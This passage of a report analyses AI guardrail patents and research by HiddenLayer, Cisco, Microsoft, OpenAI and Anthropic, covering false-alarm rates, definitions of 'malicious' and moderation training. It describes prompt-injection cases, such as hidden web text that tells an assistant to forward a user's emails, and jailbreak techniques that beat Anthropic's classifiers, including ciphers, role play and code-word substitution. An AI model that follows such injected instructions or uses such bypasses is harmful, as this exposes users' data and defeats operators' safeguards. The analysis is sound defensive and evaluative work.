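| Hen | Published 2025 | Prompts containing outside data | Blocks the prompt |
| Jones | Published 2025 | Prompt and response | Blocks, removes restricted data, or explains the refusal |

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of these systems depend on telling malicious text from harmless text. Because attacks are usually rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. In an invented example, a company's model receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, which produces 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

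The filter catches 950 attacks and misses 50. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 9,990. Of its 10,940 alarms, only 950 are right, or about 9 per cent. In general:

share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
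|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The filter catches every attack | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| One prompt in 100 is malicious | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| A second, independent filter checks every alarm | about 903 | about 100 | 90% |

Reducing a filter's false alarm rate greatly increases the share of its alarms that are right, while catching more attacks barely changes it. A company choosing a filter therefore needs to know how often the filter flags harmless prompts, as well as how many attacks it catches.

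The last row resembles HiddenLayer's arrangement, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes doubtful prompts to one that uses more. The drawback is that the two filters together catch only about 90 per cent of attacks. The improvement would also be smaller in practice, because two filters that learned from similar examples tend to make the same mistakes.

Using several classifiers side by side, as claim 1 of HiddenLayer's first patent requires, can make false alarms more common. If seven classifiers each detected one type of attack, each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and their mistakes were independent, 6.8 per cent of harmless prompts would be flagged by at least one of them, or about 68,000 in the example. A company could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for each classifier, but the filter would then miss more attacks.

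False alarms also affect which response makes sense. Flagging 9,990 harmless prompts takes up reviewers' time, while blocking them annoys customers. Blocking the senders' network addresses could be worse, because an office or a university may have many users behind one address. HiddenLayer recognises this problem and suggests combining the address with a device identifier. None of its three patents specifies the confidence level required before blocking a user.

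### How well the filters work

Only one of the three HiddenLayer patents reports a test. The other two, on the basic filter and on attack templates, give no error rates. Kawasaki and Davis used 50,000 prompts to train and test their method, half of them attacks. The attacks came from a public competition in 2023 to make a language model output a particular sentence. The harmless prompts came from a large public collection for training language models. The inventors ran the prompts through Meta's Llama 2 and trained one classifier on the activations from each of the model's 32 layers. They kept back 10 per cent of the data for testing.

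On average, the classifiers caught 99.93 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of the harmless prompts. With the same 1,000 attacks in a million prompts, this would give about 999 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 71 per cent of alarms would be for real attacks. There are several reasons to doubt that a customer would see such excellent results.

The test set contained only about 2,500 harmless prompts, so a false alarm rate of 0.04 per cent amounts to a single prompt, and the real rate could easily be several times higher. The harmless prompts were also probably easy to recognise, since they came from a different source than the malicious ones and had a different purpose. A classifier could do well by learning what competition entries look like, without learning what makes a prompt malicious. The results were very similar across all 32 layers, including the earliest,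 which have done little to interpret the text. This suggests that superficial differences may have been enough to tell the two groups apart.

To check for one kind of error, the inventors shuffled the labels at random and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell to no more than 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This shows that the classifier had found a real difference between the two sets of prompts, but not that the difference was malice. The inventors also trained Llama 2 to recognise prompt injection, which made no clear difference to the results. Although the patent's claims cover only multimodal models, the reported test used text prompts and a text model, so it provides no evidence about attacks hidden in images or sound.

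The security company TrendAI got weaker results from a similar method. Its *Guarding LLMs with a layered prompt injection representation* describes a small classifier that also reads a model's internal representation of a prompt. On the test set, the classifier's precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks caught) were both about 96 per cent. If half of the test prompts were attacks, as in HiddenLayer's test, it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million prompts with 1,000 attacks among them would produce nearly 40,000 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of all alarms would be right.

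On that assumption, TrendAI's false alarm rate is about 100 times HiddenLayer's. The companies used different data, so HiddenLayer's filter isn't necessarily better. The size of the gap shows that a single test score is a poor guide to how a filter will perform on a customer's own traffic.

A more demanding test would include harmless prompts that look like attacks. For example, "ignore my last message, I meant Tuesday" is harmless, but a filter might react to the first two words. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tested their own filter on both real attacks and harmless prompts with such trigger words. In their system, one language model generates an argument that a prompt is harmless and another generates an argument that it is an attack. This takes several model runs for each prompt, so it would suit the compute-heavy second stage of a filter better than the first.

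*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-compute defence built around a classifier that needs no language model. The classifier standardises the text, weights each word by how often it appears in the prompt and how rare it is elsewhere, and draws a simple boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. It is one stage of a larger pipeline, much as HiddenLayer's specification puts a lightweight classifier ahead of a heavier one. Standardising the text may help against attacks that use unusual characters, but attacks that avoid suspicious words are probably harder to catch this way.

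Tests on a fixed set of prompts also don't account for repeated attempts. If a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. Companies therefore have a reason to cut off repeat offenders, or to hide that they have detected an attack, even though these measures can harm innocent users.

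Better classifiers will not remove the underlying weakness. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text and does not separate its operator's instructions from the data it reads. A system that scores CVs may therefore obey an instruction that a candidate has hidden in one. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, but a lasting solution was possible because databases process commands and data differently. Cisco writes that no such solution has emerged for prompt injection and that there may never be one.

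Companies that sell or use these filters therefore combine them with other measures. Microsoft (2025) describes using tools that detect attacks, carefully written system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), and Spotlighting, a technique that helps the model keep untrusted text apart from its instructions. Cisco recommends network controls that limit what an attacker can reach after fooling a model. Of the ten filings, Micro Focus's comes closest to Cisco's approach, since its system can isolate the affected software as well as stop the prompt.

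## How the filings define "malicious"

Most of these filters sort prompts into malicious and harmless, so what they stop depends on what their makers count as malicious. The filings rarely make this clear. HiddenLayer's patents use the word in several senses, and the claims in some Cisco and Microsoft patent applications use other criteria, such as a change of topic or the source of the text. OpenAI instead lists the kinds of content its moderation product looks for.

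The definition also affects how good a filter appears to be. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a filter caught 950 of 1,000 attacks, and only 9 per cent of its alarms were correct. If the customer also counts 20,000 harmless but off-topic prompts as malicious, and the filter catches 95 per cent of those too, the share of correct alarms rises to 67 per cent, although the filter still catches the same 950 attacks.

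### HiddenLayer's several meanings

In US patent 12,248,883, HiddenLayer writes that malicious "can refer to" actions that make the model "respond in an undesired manner". It does not specify who has to find the response undesired, which could be the business that runs the model, the developer that trained it, the user or the public. The business is the most natural reading, since businesses buy these filters. Under that reading, a prompt can be malicious even if nobody intends or suffers harm.

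Other parts of the specification suggest different meanings. The background section refers to attackers' "malicious purposes", such as leaking data, getting into systems without permission and obtaining unlawful information, so "malicious" there describes what a person intends. The summary mentions malicious content, malicious actions "or other undesired" behaviour, which makes malicious behaviour only one kind of undesired behaviour.

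A passage on training also defines malicious prompts as those that make the classifier itself behave in an undesired way. Taken literally, this definition means that a prompt the classifier handled correctly could not be malicious. HiddenLayer presumably meant the model that the classifier protects. The same sentence appears in *GenAI prompt injection classifier training using prompt attack structures*, which HiddenLayer filed about six months later.

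The systems described in the patents also sort prompts by "threat severity", with categories such as malicious, suspicious, unknown and benign. Despite the name, these categories measure how suspicious a prompt looks, not how much damage it could do. A request for help with a bomb and an attempt to make a chatbot swear could both count as malicious if the classifier flagged both with high confidence. Microsoft, by contrast, rates some vulnerabilities in its AI systems by what they expose. A flaw that reveals another user's confidential input is rated "important", while one that reveals only general or public information is rated "low".

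HiddenLayer's other set of categories has seven types of attack, but the descriptions of four of them use the word "malicious". For instance, HiddenLayer describes a context termination attack as getting a "malicious response" by asking the model to fill in blanks, without explaining what makes the response malicious. Some of the techniques also have innocent uses. Someone who enjoys puzzles might give a model a coded message and name the cipher, which would fit the description of an encryption attack. The description of the persona attack, which HiddenLayer calls "direct task deflection", is more informative because it covers directing the model to do anything it is not meant to do, harmful or not.

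HiddenLayer's later filings leave the meaning of "malicious" unclear. *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* has a passage corresponding to the one that defines the term in the earlier patent, but without the definition. However, it incorporates two earlier applications by reference, so any definition in them would count as part of its text. In another HiddenLayer application, which Prosecution Insights reproduces in part, a claim covers a prompt that contains malicious content "or elicits undesired model behavior". If "malicious" already meant causing an undesired response, the quoted phrase would add little.

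HiddenLayer's researchers are more careful in their own writing. In a summary on the company's *Innovation Hub*, they define attacks as inputs designed to override or redirect an application's intended behaviour, "often for malicious purposes", so the definition also covers attacks that are not malicious.

The training examples give a better idea of what HiddenLayer's filters might look for. In the patent on attack templates, the strings labelled malicious include requests to explain how to build a bomb, to threaten the user and to delete system files, while a request for a cake recipe is labelled benign. However, one of the sample attacks only tries to make the model announce that someone has hacked it, which would do no harm in itself. HiddenLayer tested the activation method on attacks from a competition with a similarly harmless goal. It calls both kinds of prompt malicious, but a classifier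 trained on the dangerous requests may learn to recognise danger, while one trained on the harmless attacks may learn to recognise attempts to override instructions.

### What Cisco and Microsoft use instead

Cisco's semantic analysis application measures how much a prompt's topics vary instead of defining "malicious". According to Prosecution Insights, some narrower claims add a check for incoherent sentences, which compares pairs of words, such as nouns and their adjectives, with pairs in ordinary text. Neither measurement accounts for harm or intent.

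The main claim in Cisco's task control application depends on whether a response is authorised, not on malice. According to Prosecution Insights, narrower claims involve comparing the task with a "task control policy". The examiner cites an earlier application by Channapattan, in which a filter looks for language that may be malicious "or that may violate a constraint" set by the system. Channapattan recognises that users may include harmful content by accident.

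A Microsoft application relies on where the text came from. Its claims, as reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Preventing Attacks on Generative Models* (2026), describe putting outside data in a separate section of the prompt and telling the model to ignore any instruction there. The model should therefore ignore a hidden request to answer in French as well as one to steal passwords. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a related patent from the security company Preamble as covering ways to label instructions from trusted and untrusted sources with incompatible sets of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The patent also covers classifiers that filter out malicious prompts.

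Another Microsoft application has a much broader target. It describes adverse results as "malicious, adversarial, off-topic, or other unwanted", as quoted in The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Patent Protects AI Models from Data Security "Jailbreak"*. The application lists off-topic results separately from malicious ones, but the system is meant to prevent both. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* puts off-topic behaviour under reliability, separate from the measures against attacks and misuse.

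The Jones application, which an examiner cited against Micro Focus, uses another standard. In the passage Prosecution Insights quotes, the system determines whether the "intent of an input text" is to manipulate the model or extract information from it. Only the writer has an intent, so a classifier has to guess it from the wording.

### OpenAI's list of content

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that checks text and images for 13 categories of content, none of which concerns disobeying the operator. The categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual material and violence, with narrower categories for cases such as threats, sexual content involving minors and graphic violence.

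The definitions are fairly specific. The phrase "how to shoplift" counts as illicit. Hateful content about a religion or ethnicity counts as hate, but hateful content about chess players counts as harassment because they are not a protected group. The sexual category excludes sex education. The model still performs better on some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.95 for sexual content but 0.64 for threatening harassment, on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Part of that gap may reflect how common each category was in the test data, which affects this kind of score.

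Content in one of these categories is not necessarily malicious or even harmful. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores more than 0.8 for violence. A model's refusal to help with a weapon can also trigger a flag, because it discusses harmful content. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies and not to block content automatically. One category does depend on the speaker's intentions, but it covers people who express an intention to harm themselves, and they are people in need of help, not attackers.

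The patents differ from developer documentation partly because developers need to know what a flag means before they can act on it, while patent drafters are trying to cover many possible products. Cisco's own documents differ in the same way. A Cisco (2025) data sheet advertises tests of customers' models that cover more than 50 safety categories and more than 45 prompt injection techniques, far more detail than in the claims described above.

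### Three tests and four prompts

These definitions combine three tests. The instruction test is whether the text breaks the operator's instructions or is written to make the model break them. The harm test is whether the content or its likely use is harmful, and the intent test is whether the sender means to cause harm. The table applies these tests to four invented prompts.

| Prompt | Does it break the operator's instructions? | Is the content or likely use harmful? | Does the sender intend harm? |
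|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a general chatbot, in plain words, how to build a bomb | Only if the operator has banned the subject | Yes | Unknown |
| A customer asks a bank's chatbot for a poem about the sea | Yes, if the bank has limited it to banking | No | No |
| Hidden text in a web page tells an assistant to forward the reader's emails | Yes | Yes | The page's author does, but the user does not |
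| A researcher hired by the bank tells its chatbot to ignore its instructions and print a harmless sentence | Yes, although the bank approved the test | No | No |

The tests agree only about the hidden text, and only if its author counts as the sender. The person whose device submitted the prompt is the victim. Microsoft says this kind of attack can steal the user's data or make the model act with the user's credentials. HiddenLayer's patents list blocking the requester's network address as one possible response, but here that would block the victim instead of the attacker.

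The request about the bomb fails the harm test and would fall into OpenAI's illicit categories. But it does not try to trick the model or override any instruction, so a filter trained only on prompt injection might let it through. The intent test helps little here because a novelist and a bomber could send the same words.

The poem and the researcher's prompt get the same answers, but the bank would want to treat them differently. It would probably prefer its chatbot to decline the poem politely and offer help with an account. It would want the filter to block the researcher's prompt, since the researcher is checking whether the filter would stop a real attacker sending the same text. Exempting people who say they are testing security would be risky. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that Cisco's threat researchers found models especially susceptible to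 malicious prompts disguised as such tests.

Companies also apply different tests to similar products and threats. Microsoft uses the instruction test in its documentation for Prompt Shields, a filter for detecting attacks on models, where it describes several types of attack as attempts to get around the system's rules. On a promotional page, however, it credits the same product with "understanding the intent behind user inputs". In an article on jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) lists violating an operator's policies and executing malicious instructions as separate harms.

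Cisco's list of threats defines intellectual property theft partly by the intent to cause economic harm, but model theft as unauthorised copying, whatever the motive. It also lists extracting a model's system prompt as an attack, whereas Microsoft does not consider the ability to do so a vulnerability. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether the same event was a problem.

### Why drafters choose broad words

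A broad word can make a patent cover more products. If a claim covered only filters for hate speech, a competitor could sell a filter for weapon instructions without infringing it. "Malicious" could cover both, along with attacks that nobody has invented yet.

It also allows for policies that change over time or differ between customers. Applicants cannot add to a specification later, so a list of banned subjects from 2024 might soon be out of date. Cisco lets customers adjust its rules on matters such as explicit language and what counts as sensitive information, so a claim tied to one company's rules might not cover a product configured for another.

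Loose wording can also work against the patent owner. US courts normally give the words in a claim their ordinary meaning unless the specification clearly defines them otherwise, and "can refer to" may be too tentative to count as a clear definition. Suppose HiddenLayer sued a company whose filter blocked only off-topic questions. The company could argue that nobody would ordinarily call a request for a poem malicious, so the patent does not cover its product. A broad claim is also easier to defeat with prior art, because it covers more of what others have already published.

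A claim can also be invalid because it is indefinite. A broad claim can still be definite, since a phrase like "any prompt containing a number" is clear. US law requires claims to identify the invention distinctly, and in *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014) the Supreme Court held that a skilled reader must be able to tell with reasonable certainty what a claim covers. Later that year, in *Interval Licensing v. AOL*, an appeals court found claims on displaying content in an "unobtrusive manner" indefinite, because the phrase depended on a user's opinion and the patent gave no clear way to judge it.

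A similar objection applies to "undesired manner", which appears in both the specification and claim 1 of HiddenLayer's first patent. HiddenLayer could reply that the claim makes the phrase more concrete by requiring classifiers trained to detect particular types of attack. The patent office granted the patent, so it evidently accepted the wording, but a court could still disagree.

Replacing "malicious" with a more technical term does not remove the risk of an indefiniteness rejection. According to Prosecution Insights, an examiner rejected the claims as indefinite in Microsoft's application on separating outside data in March 2026, partly because it was unclear what counts as an "instruction".

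### Obedience to the customer or a drafting habit

The vague wording could mean that companies treat safety as obedience to the customer. A filter would then serve to make the model do what the business running it wants, and preventing harm would matter only if that business cared about it. Several filings fit this reading. HiddenLayer's "undesired" most naturally means undesired by the operator, Microsoft's list ends with "other unwanted" results, and Cisco's task control system enforces a policy.

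HiddenLayer's training examples fit less well with a definition of "malicious" as whatever the customer doesn't want. In the patent on attack templates, the cake recipe counts as benign, even though a bank might not want its chatbot to provide one, and most of the malicious examples would be harmful whoever ran the model. The harms listed in the background section, such as data leaks and unauthorised access, are also more specific than displeasing a customer.

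The vagueness may instead be a drafting habit, with the working definition set by the training labels and the customer's settings. HiddenLayer's patents give this some support. They share passages, and one law firm, Jones Day, had a role in developing the portfolio, so the patents probably reuse standard wording. The best evidence is the mistaken definition that refers to the classifier. If HiddenLayer had meant these sentences as a careful statement of what it considers malicious, somebody would probably have noticed the error before repeating it in a second patent.

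Training labels reflect the security company's judgement about what is dangerous, while customer settings reflect the customer's preferences. If the settings determine most of what a filter blocks, the obedience reading is largely right about the product, even if the patent's wording is only habitual.

Drafting habit seems the better explanation for HiddenLayer's wording. Obedience to the operator's policy is central to the design in Cisco's task control application. That doesn't show that Cisco views safety this way in general, since its products also check for harmful content.

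A company's instructions to the people who label its training data would be better evidence than more patents. They would show whether labellers mark a harmless off-topic request as malicious, but companies have little reason to publish them. A product's default settings would also help, especially if customers cannot turn some protections off. A researcher could check whether the definition reflects drafting habit by comparing filings that different law firms wrote for the same company. If the definition changed with the law firm, it would probably be weak evidence of the company's views.

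An outsider could also test a product directly with a case where obedience and harm prevention conflict. For example, a debt collector might instruct its chatbot to threaten borrowers with violence, and a borrower might try to persuade the chatbot to stop. A filter built purely for obedience would block the borrower's message and let the threats through, while one built to prevent harm would do the opposite.

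## What model developers patent and what they only publish

Most of the guardrail filings described so far belong to companies that sell security products. Companies that train their own language models also work on safety, but outsiders know about it mainly from their research papers and posts. OpenAI has filed for patents on several guardrails, but on almost nothing that directly concerns alignment. Anthropic has filed hardly any patent applications of its own, although it has published detailed accounts of a filter that resembles some patented ones.

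### Counting OpenAI's patents

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, a July 2026 analysis by the patent services company PatentVest, lists 69 patent families belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself, none before mid-2022. It acquired the other 20 in 2024, 16 by buying the chip start-up Rain Neuromorphics and four by buying the database company Rockset. The acquired patents concern AI chips and database searches, so they aren't evidence of how OpenAI approaches safety.

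PatentVest uses the word "family" loosely. It counts the US and international applications on ChatGPT's memory feature as two families, and three applications on one computer-use system as three families. It also calls all 69 "patents", but judging by the letter codes in their publication numbers, 26 of OpenAI's own 49 are granted US patents and the other 23 are applications.

PatentVest says the 69 families cover only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, but that estimate fits the 49 families that were not purchased much better. Grouping the filings that PatentVest describes as versions of the same invention reduces those 49 to about 35, and the 20 purchased patents, on subjects from nanowires to streaming data, would add many more. PatentVest also says repeat filings inflate the count by roughly a third. That is close to the 40% inflation from 49 filings on 35 inventions, whereas 69 filings would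 nearly double the count.

WIPO counted only 35 OpenAI filings in late 2025. Its count covered only generative AI, which excludes the chips and databases and perhaps a few others, such as a patent on speech recognition. Timing explains part of the remaining difference. Five of the 49 have publication numbers from 2026, and at least two more probably became public only that year, when the patent office granted them. WIPO could therefore have seen at most 42, and it may have merged some that PatentVest counts separately. The similarity between WIPO's 35 filings and PatentVest's 34 to 36 inventions is probably a coincidence.

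Many of the filings date from around the time of OpenAI's product launches. OpenAI filed for a patent on Canvas, its tool for editing documents with ChatGPT, three days before releasing it. Four filings on its video generator, Sora, have a priority date one day before the announcement. This timing makes legal sense because a launch, like a paper, can count as prior art.

### Safety measures in the filings

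Four of OpenAI's roughly 35 inventions include a substantial safety measure, and all four measures are guardrails. They classify harmful content, remove personal data, check custom assistants before release, and screen an agent's actions.

The patent on personal data (US 12,387,007) uses two models. According to PatentVest, a large "teacher" model learns to distinguish, for example, a public name in a news story from a private one in a medical record. A smaller "student" model learns to make the same judgements and then makes them in practice at lower cost.

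OpenAI's Privacy Filter tool closely matches this description. OpenAI (2025) said in August 2025 that it uses the tool to mask personal information in training data, and gave the example of distinguishing a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI released a model of the same name for others to use. OpenAI describes the released model as small, suited to large volumes of text and able to take context into account. OpenAI therefore probably uses something close to the invention, although these descriptions don't confirm that the small model learned from a larger one.

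The patent on custom assistants (US 12,406,207) covers a system for building what OpenAI calls GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. An evaluator model checks each new assistant against OpenAI's policies before it goes live. According to The Daily Upside's report on OpenAI's application for such a system, the check also covers security standards, and the system blocks the release if it finds a problem. But the application's stated goal is to make the model faster and reduce the computing power it needs. A search for safety patents by title could easily miss it.

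The three computer-use patent applications cover software that operates other programs for the user. The software sends a model a screenshot, receives an instruction such as where to click, and carries it out. Before the software acts, a safety layer checks the model's description of the planned action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. A separate step checks that the click will land on the right button. PatentVest links the applications to Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent.

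The safety layer depends on the model describing its actions accurately. A model misled by a hidden instruction on a web page may describe a harmful click as routine. A filter that examines the page itself, like the one in Hen's application, might catch the instruction earlier.

A few other filings have smaller safety features. One patent on connecting ChatGPT to outside services includes a check that a service's description file comes from its owner's website. OpenAI does patent guardrails, although they account for only four of about 35 inventions and PatentVest concludes that the company has "no real fence around safety".

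### Moderation in a patent, a paper and a product

OpenAI's application on content classification (US 2024/0362421) is unusually easy to compare with practice, because OpenAI's researchers had already explained how they built such a system. In August 2022 they first posted *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early version of the company's free moderation model.

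The researchers first defined the categories of content and wrote instructions for the people who would label examples. They then had to find enough harmful examples. Only 0.04 per cent of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm, and 0.017 per cent included hateful threats, so labelling prompts at random would have wasted nearly all the effort.

Their solution was active learning, which uses the model's scores to help choose the examples that people label. The team masked personal data in a large batch of real traffic and scored it with the latest model. They picked some examples at random, some that the model scored as probably harmful, and some with scores near 0.5, the most uncertain. After people labelled these, the team retrained the model and repeated the process. In a test with three rounds of selection, about 40 per cent of the examples chosen by active learning had at least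 one harmful label, compared with 3.4 per cent of those chosen at random.

To find labelling mistakes, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. When a model disagreed with a label, the team flagged the example. Auditors then checked a sample of the flagged examples, and if more than 30 per cent had the wrong label, people labelled all of them again.

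The researchers also checked whether the model was reacting to the right words. An early version had confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team removed pieces of each text until its score fell below 0.8, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16 and exposed the words the model relied on. They estimated that about 97 per cent of these words were truly unsafe. Testers found that the model gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. To correct such errors, the team added artificial examples, such as the same insult aimed at a group of people in one example and at a blanket in another.

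The table compares the paper with PatentVest's summary of the patent application and with OpenAI's documentation for the current product.

| Step | Patent application | Paper | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the content | Sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm material | The same, plus harassment | 13 categories, in text and images |
| Choosing examples | Not in PatentVest's summary | Active learning on real traffic | Active learning on real data |
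| Correcting the data | Cleans the data and retrains until the model stabilises | Models flag doubtful labels for people to check | Labelling by experts |
| Checking for overreaction to single words | Yes | Yes, by removing words and by human testing | Not in the documentation |
| Adding artificial examples | Not in PatentVest's summary | Yes, for rare categories and known errors | Yes, for specific needs |

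The repeated cleaning and the check for overreaction to single words are distinctive enough that the application and the paper probably describe versions of the same work. In its document on the current model, OpenAI outlines a similar training cycle and refers readers to the technical paper for details. Together, these sources are good evidence that OpenAI uses at least the general method, but that evidence comes mostly from the paper and the documentation, and would be much weaker with the patent application alone. OpenAI has also developed the product since 2022, for example by letting developers request moderation scores together with a model's answer.

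The paper also reports a failure, which a patent applicant has little reason to disclose. When the team added a large amount of machine-written text to the training data, labelled by what they had asked the model to write, performance got worse. HiddenLayer's plan to train filters on prompts built from attack templates could run into the same problem. Markov and colleagues suspected that the extra text hurt because they already had plenty of carefully labelled data, so a start-up with few examples of real attacks might still benefit.

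A competitor could learn the method from the paper but would lack the most valuable data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained only on public data scored 0.417 at detecting hateful content in OpenAI's real traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.843. Real traffic also produced the larger gain in most other categories. OpenAI released some labelled public examples, but cited privacy and legal reasons for not sharing a test set that included its users' prompts.

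A company can also publish a technique and still seek a patent on it, as OpenAI did with its moderation work. The application's number indicates that the patent office published the application in 2024. If that was 18 months after the first filing, OpenAI first filed between July 2022 and June 2023, either before the paper appeared or within the grace period that US law allows. That grace period does not apply in Europe, and PatentVest lists no foreign version of the application.

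### Alignment and training in the filings

PatentVest also writes that none of OpenAI's patents covers an alignment method, but one of the granted patents on its list, US 11,983,488, includes the step of "aligning the language model based on the output text using machine learning". The step is part of the claim on generating and editing text that IPKat reproduces. That claim requires repeated cycles of training with data, such as labelled examples or demonstrations, and with some measure of the results.

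Developers commonly train models to follow instructions using demonstrations and ratings of good answers, so this step in OpenAI's patent claim is an alignment method in the ordinary sense. But the claim gives few details of how to do it and covers it only in combination with all the other steps. A rival could align a model this way without infringing the claim, provided it did not also generate and edit text as the claim describes. OpenAI has therefore patented a way of editing text that includes alignment, and the patent gives it little control over alignment itself.

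PatentVest's own list conflicts with its related statement that no OpenAI patent covers a model's architecture or initial training. One patent, with "contrastive pre-training" in its title, covers a way to train models that turn text and code into embeddings. Another covers a speech recognition model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio. One patent application describes the architecture of the video model Sora, and another explains how to write better captions for training images. OpenAI has also applied for a patent on letting users react to answers with a thumbs-up or a heart. The reactions serve partly as training feedback, which is close to the usual alignment methods.

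The list better supports the narrower conclusion that none of the 49 filings appears to be mainly about the architecture, initial training or alignment of OpenAI's general-purpose language models. PatentVest acknowledges that it relied mostly on specifications and had not closely analysed the claims, which may be why it missed the alignment step.

### Anthropic's purchased patents and published filters

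Anthropic owns far fewer patents than Google or Microsoft, and it bought nearly all of them. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 61 patents and applications in 18 families in September 2025, of which Anthropic had acquired 60. Nine of the 61 were abandoned or withdrawn applications. PatentVest counted about 17 families in July 2026 and found IBM's name on the oldest, which have priority dates going back to 2016. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so treating every patent it owns as its own invention would include some that predate the company.

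The exception is US patent 12,387,036, granted in August 2025, which covers an agent that operates software through its visual interface. Lumenci lists one patent as originally assigned to Anthropic, and PatentVest identifies it as this one. "Originally assigned" means that Anthropic was the first recorded owner, which does not prove that its staff made the invention.

Anthropic has been much more open about its safety work in publications than in patents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a guardrail against jailbreaks, particularly those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of principles that defines which content is acceptable. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but not for mustard gas.

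Anthropic's model Claude uses the constitution to write many prompts and answers, both harmless and harmful. To vary them, Anthropic translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes. To reduce false alarms, it also trains both classifiers on harmless questions written by a contractor.

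In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Claude's refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on every question. Anthropic described the most successful methods, which included ciphers, role play and replacing the name of a chemical weapon with a harmless word such as "water".

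In a later post, Anthropic describes an improved version that responds to such attacks. A classifier that checked only the answer could miss instructions that used a code word, so the new system checks the question and answer together. A first classifier, which needs little computing power, examines Claude's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful stage. The whole system adds about 1 per cent to the computing power used. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. In the earlier example of a million prompts, that would be about 500 wrongly refused prompts instead of 9,990.

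HiddenLayer's patents describe versions of the main ideas in Anthropic's posts, including generating artificial attacks for training, using a classifier that needs little compute to choose what a more compute-intensive one examines, and reading a model's activations. Anthropic's posts are more useful for judging whether these ideas work, because they report compute use, false refusals and successful attacks. The only test in HiddenLayer's three patents used a much easier set of prompts than Anthropic's tests did.

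It is too early to conclude that Anthropic has chosen not to patent the classifiers. If it applied only in the United States and used the whole grace period after its February 2025 announcement, the application might not appear until August 2027. An application on the improved version could appear even later.

### What the companies publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The five companies contributed to 383 of these, or 15 to 18 per cent of the companies' papers, depending on whether the study's total for the companies already includes the safety papers.

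The next table compares the companies' papers on generative AI of all kinds with their patents. The paper counts come from Strauss and colleagues, who divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. The patent counts for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come from WIPO, and Anthropic's comes from Lumenci.

| Company | Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Patents |
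|---|---|---|
| Google | 969 | 1,083 families |
| Microsoft | 369 | 865 families |
| OpenAI | 64 | 35 filings |
| Anthropic | 62 | 1, excluding purchases |

The columns cover different periods and the patent counts use different units, so only large differences are meaningful. Google publishes the most papers and also owns the most patents, so a company does not have to choose between publishing and patenting. OpenAI and Anthropic published nearly the same number of papers, but OpenAI has filed for far more patents. Neither company patents its core science. PatentVest treats this as a rule for the whole field, but it did not examine the much larger patent portfolios of Google and Microsoft.

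The papers cover different subjects from the patents. Strauss and colleagues found that company research on safety concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only four papers in their database dealt with moderation and filtering, while HiddenLayer alone reported 14 patents on protecting language models in 2025. The researchers classified papers by title and abstract, so they may have put some work on filters under other headings, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

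An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), shows in more detail how much of the research concerned alignment. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpreting what happens inside a model | 19 |
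| Making models behave reliably on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Other subjects | 11 |

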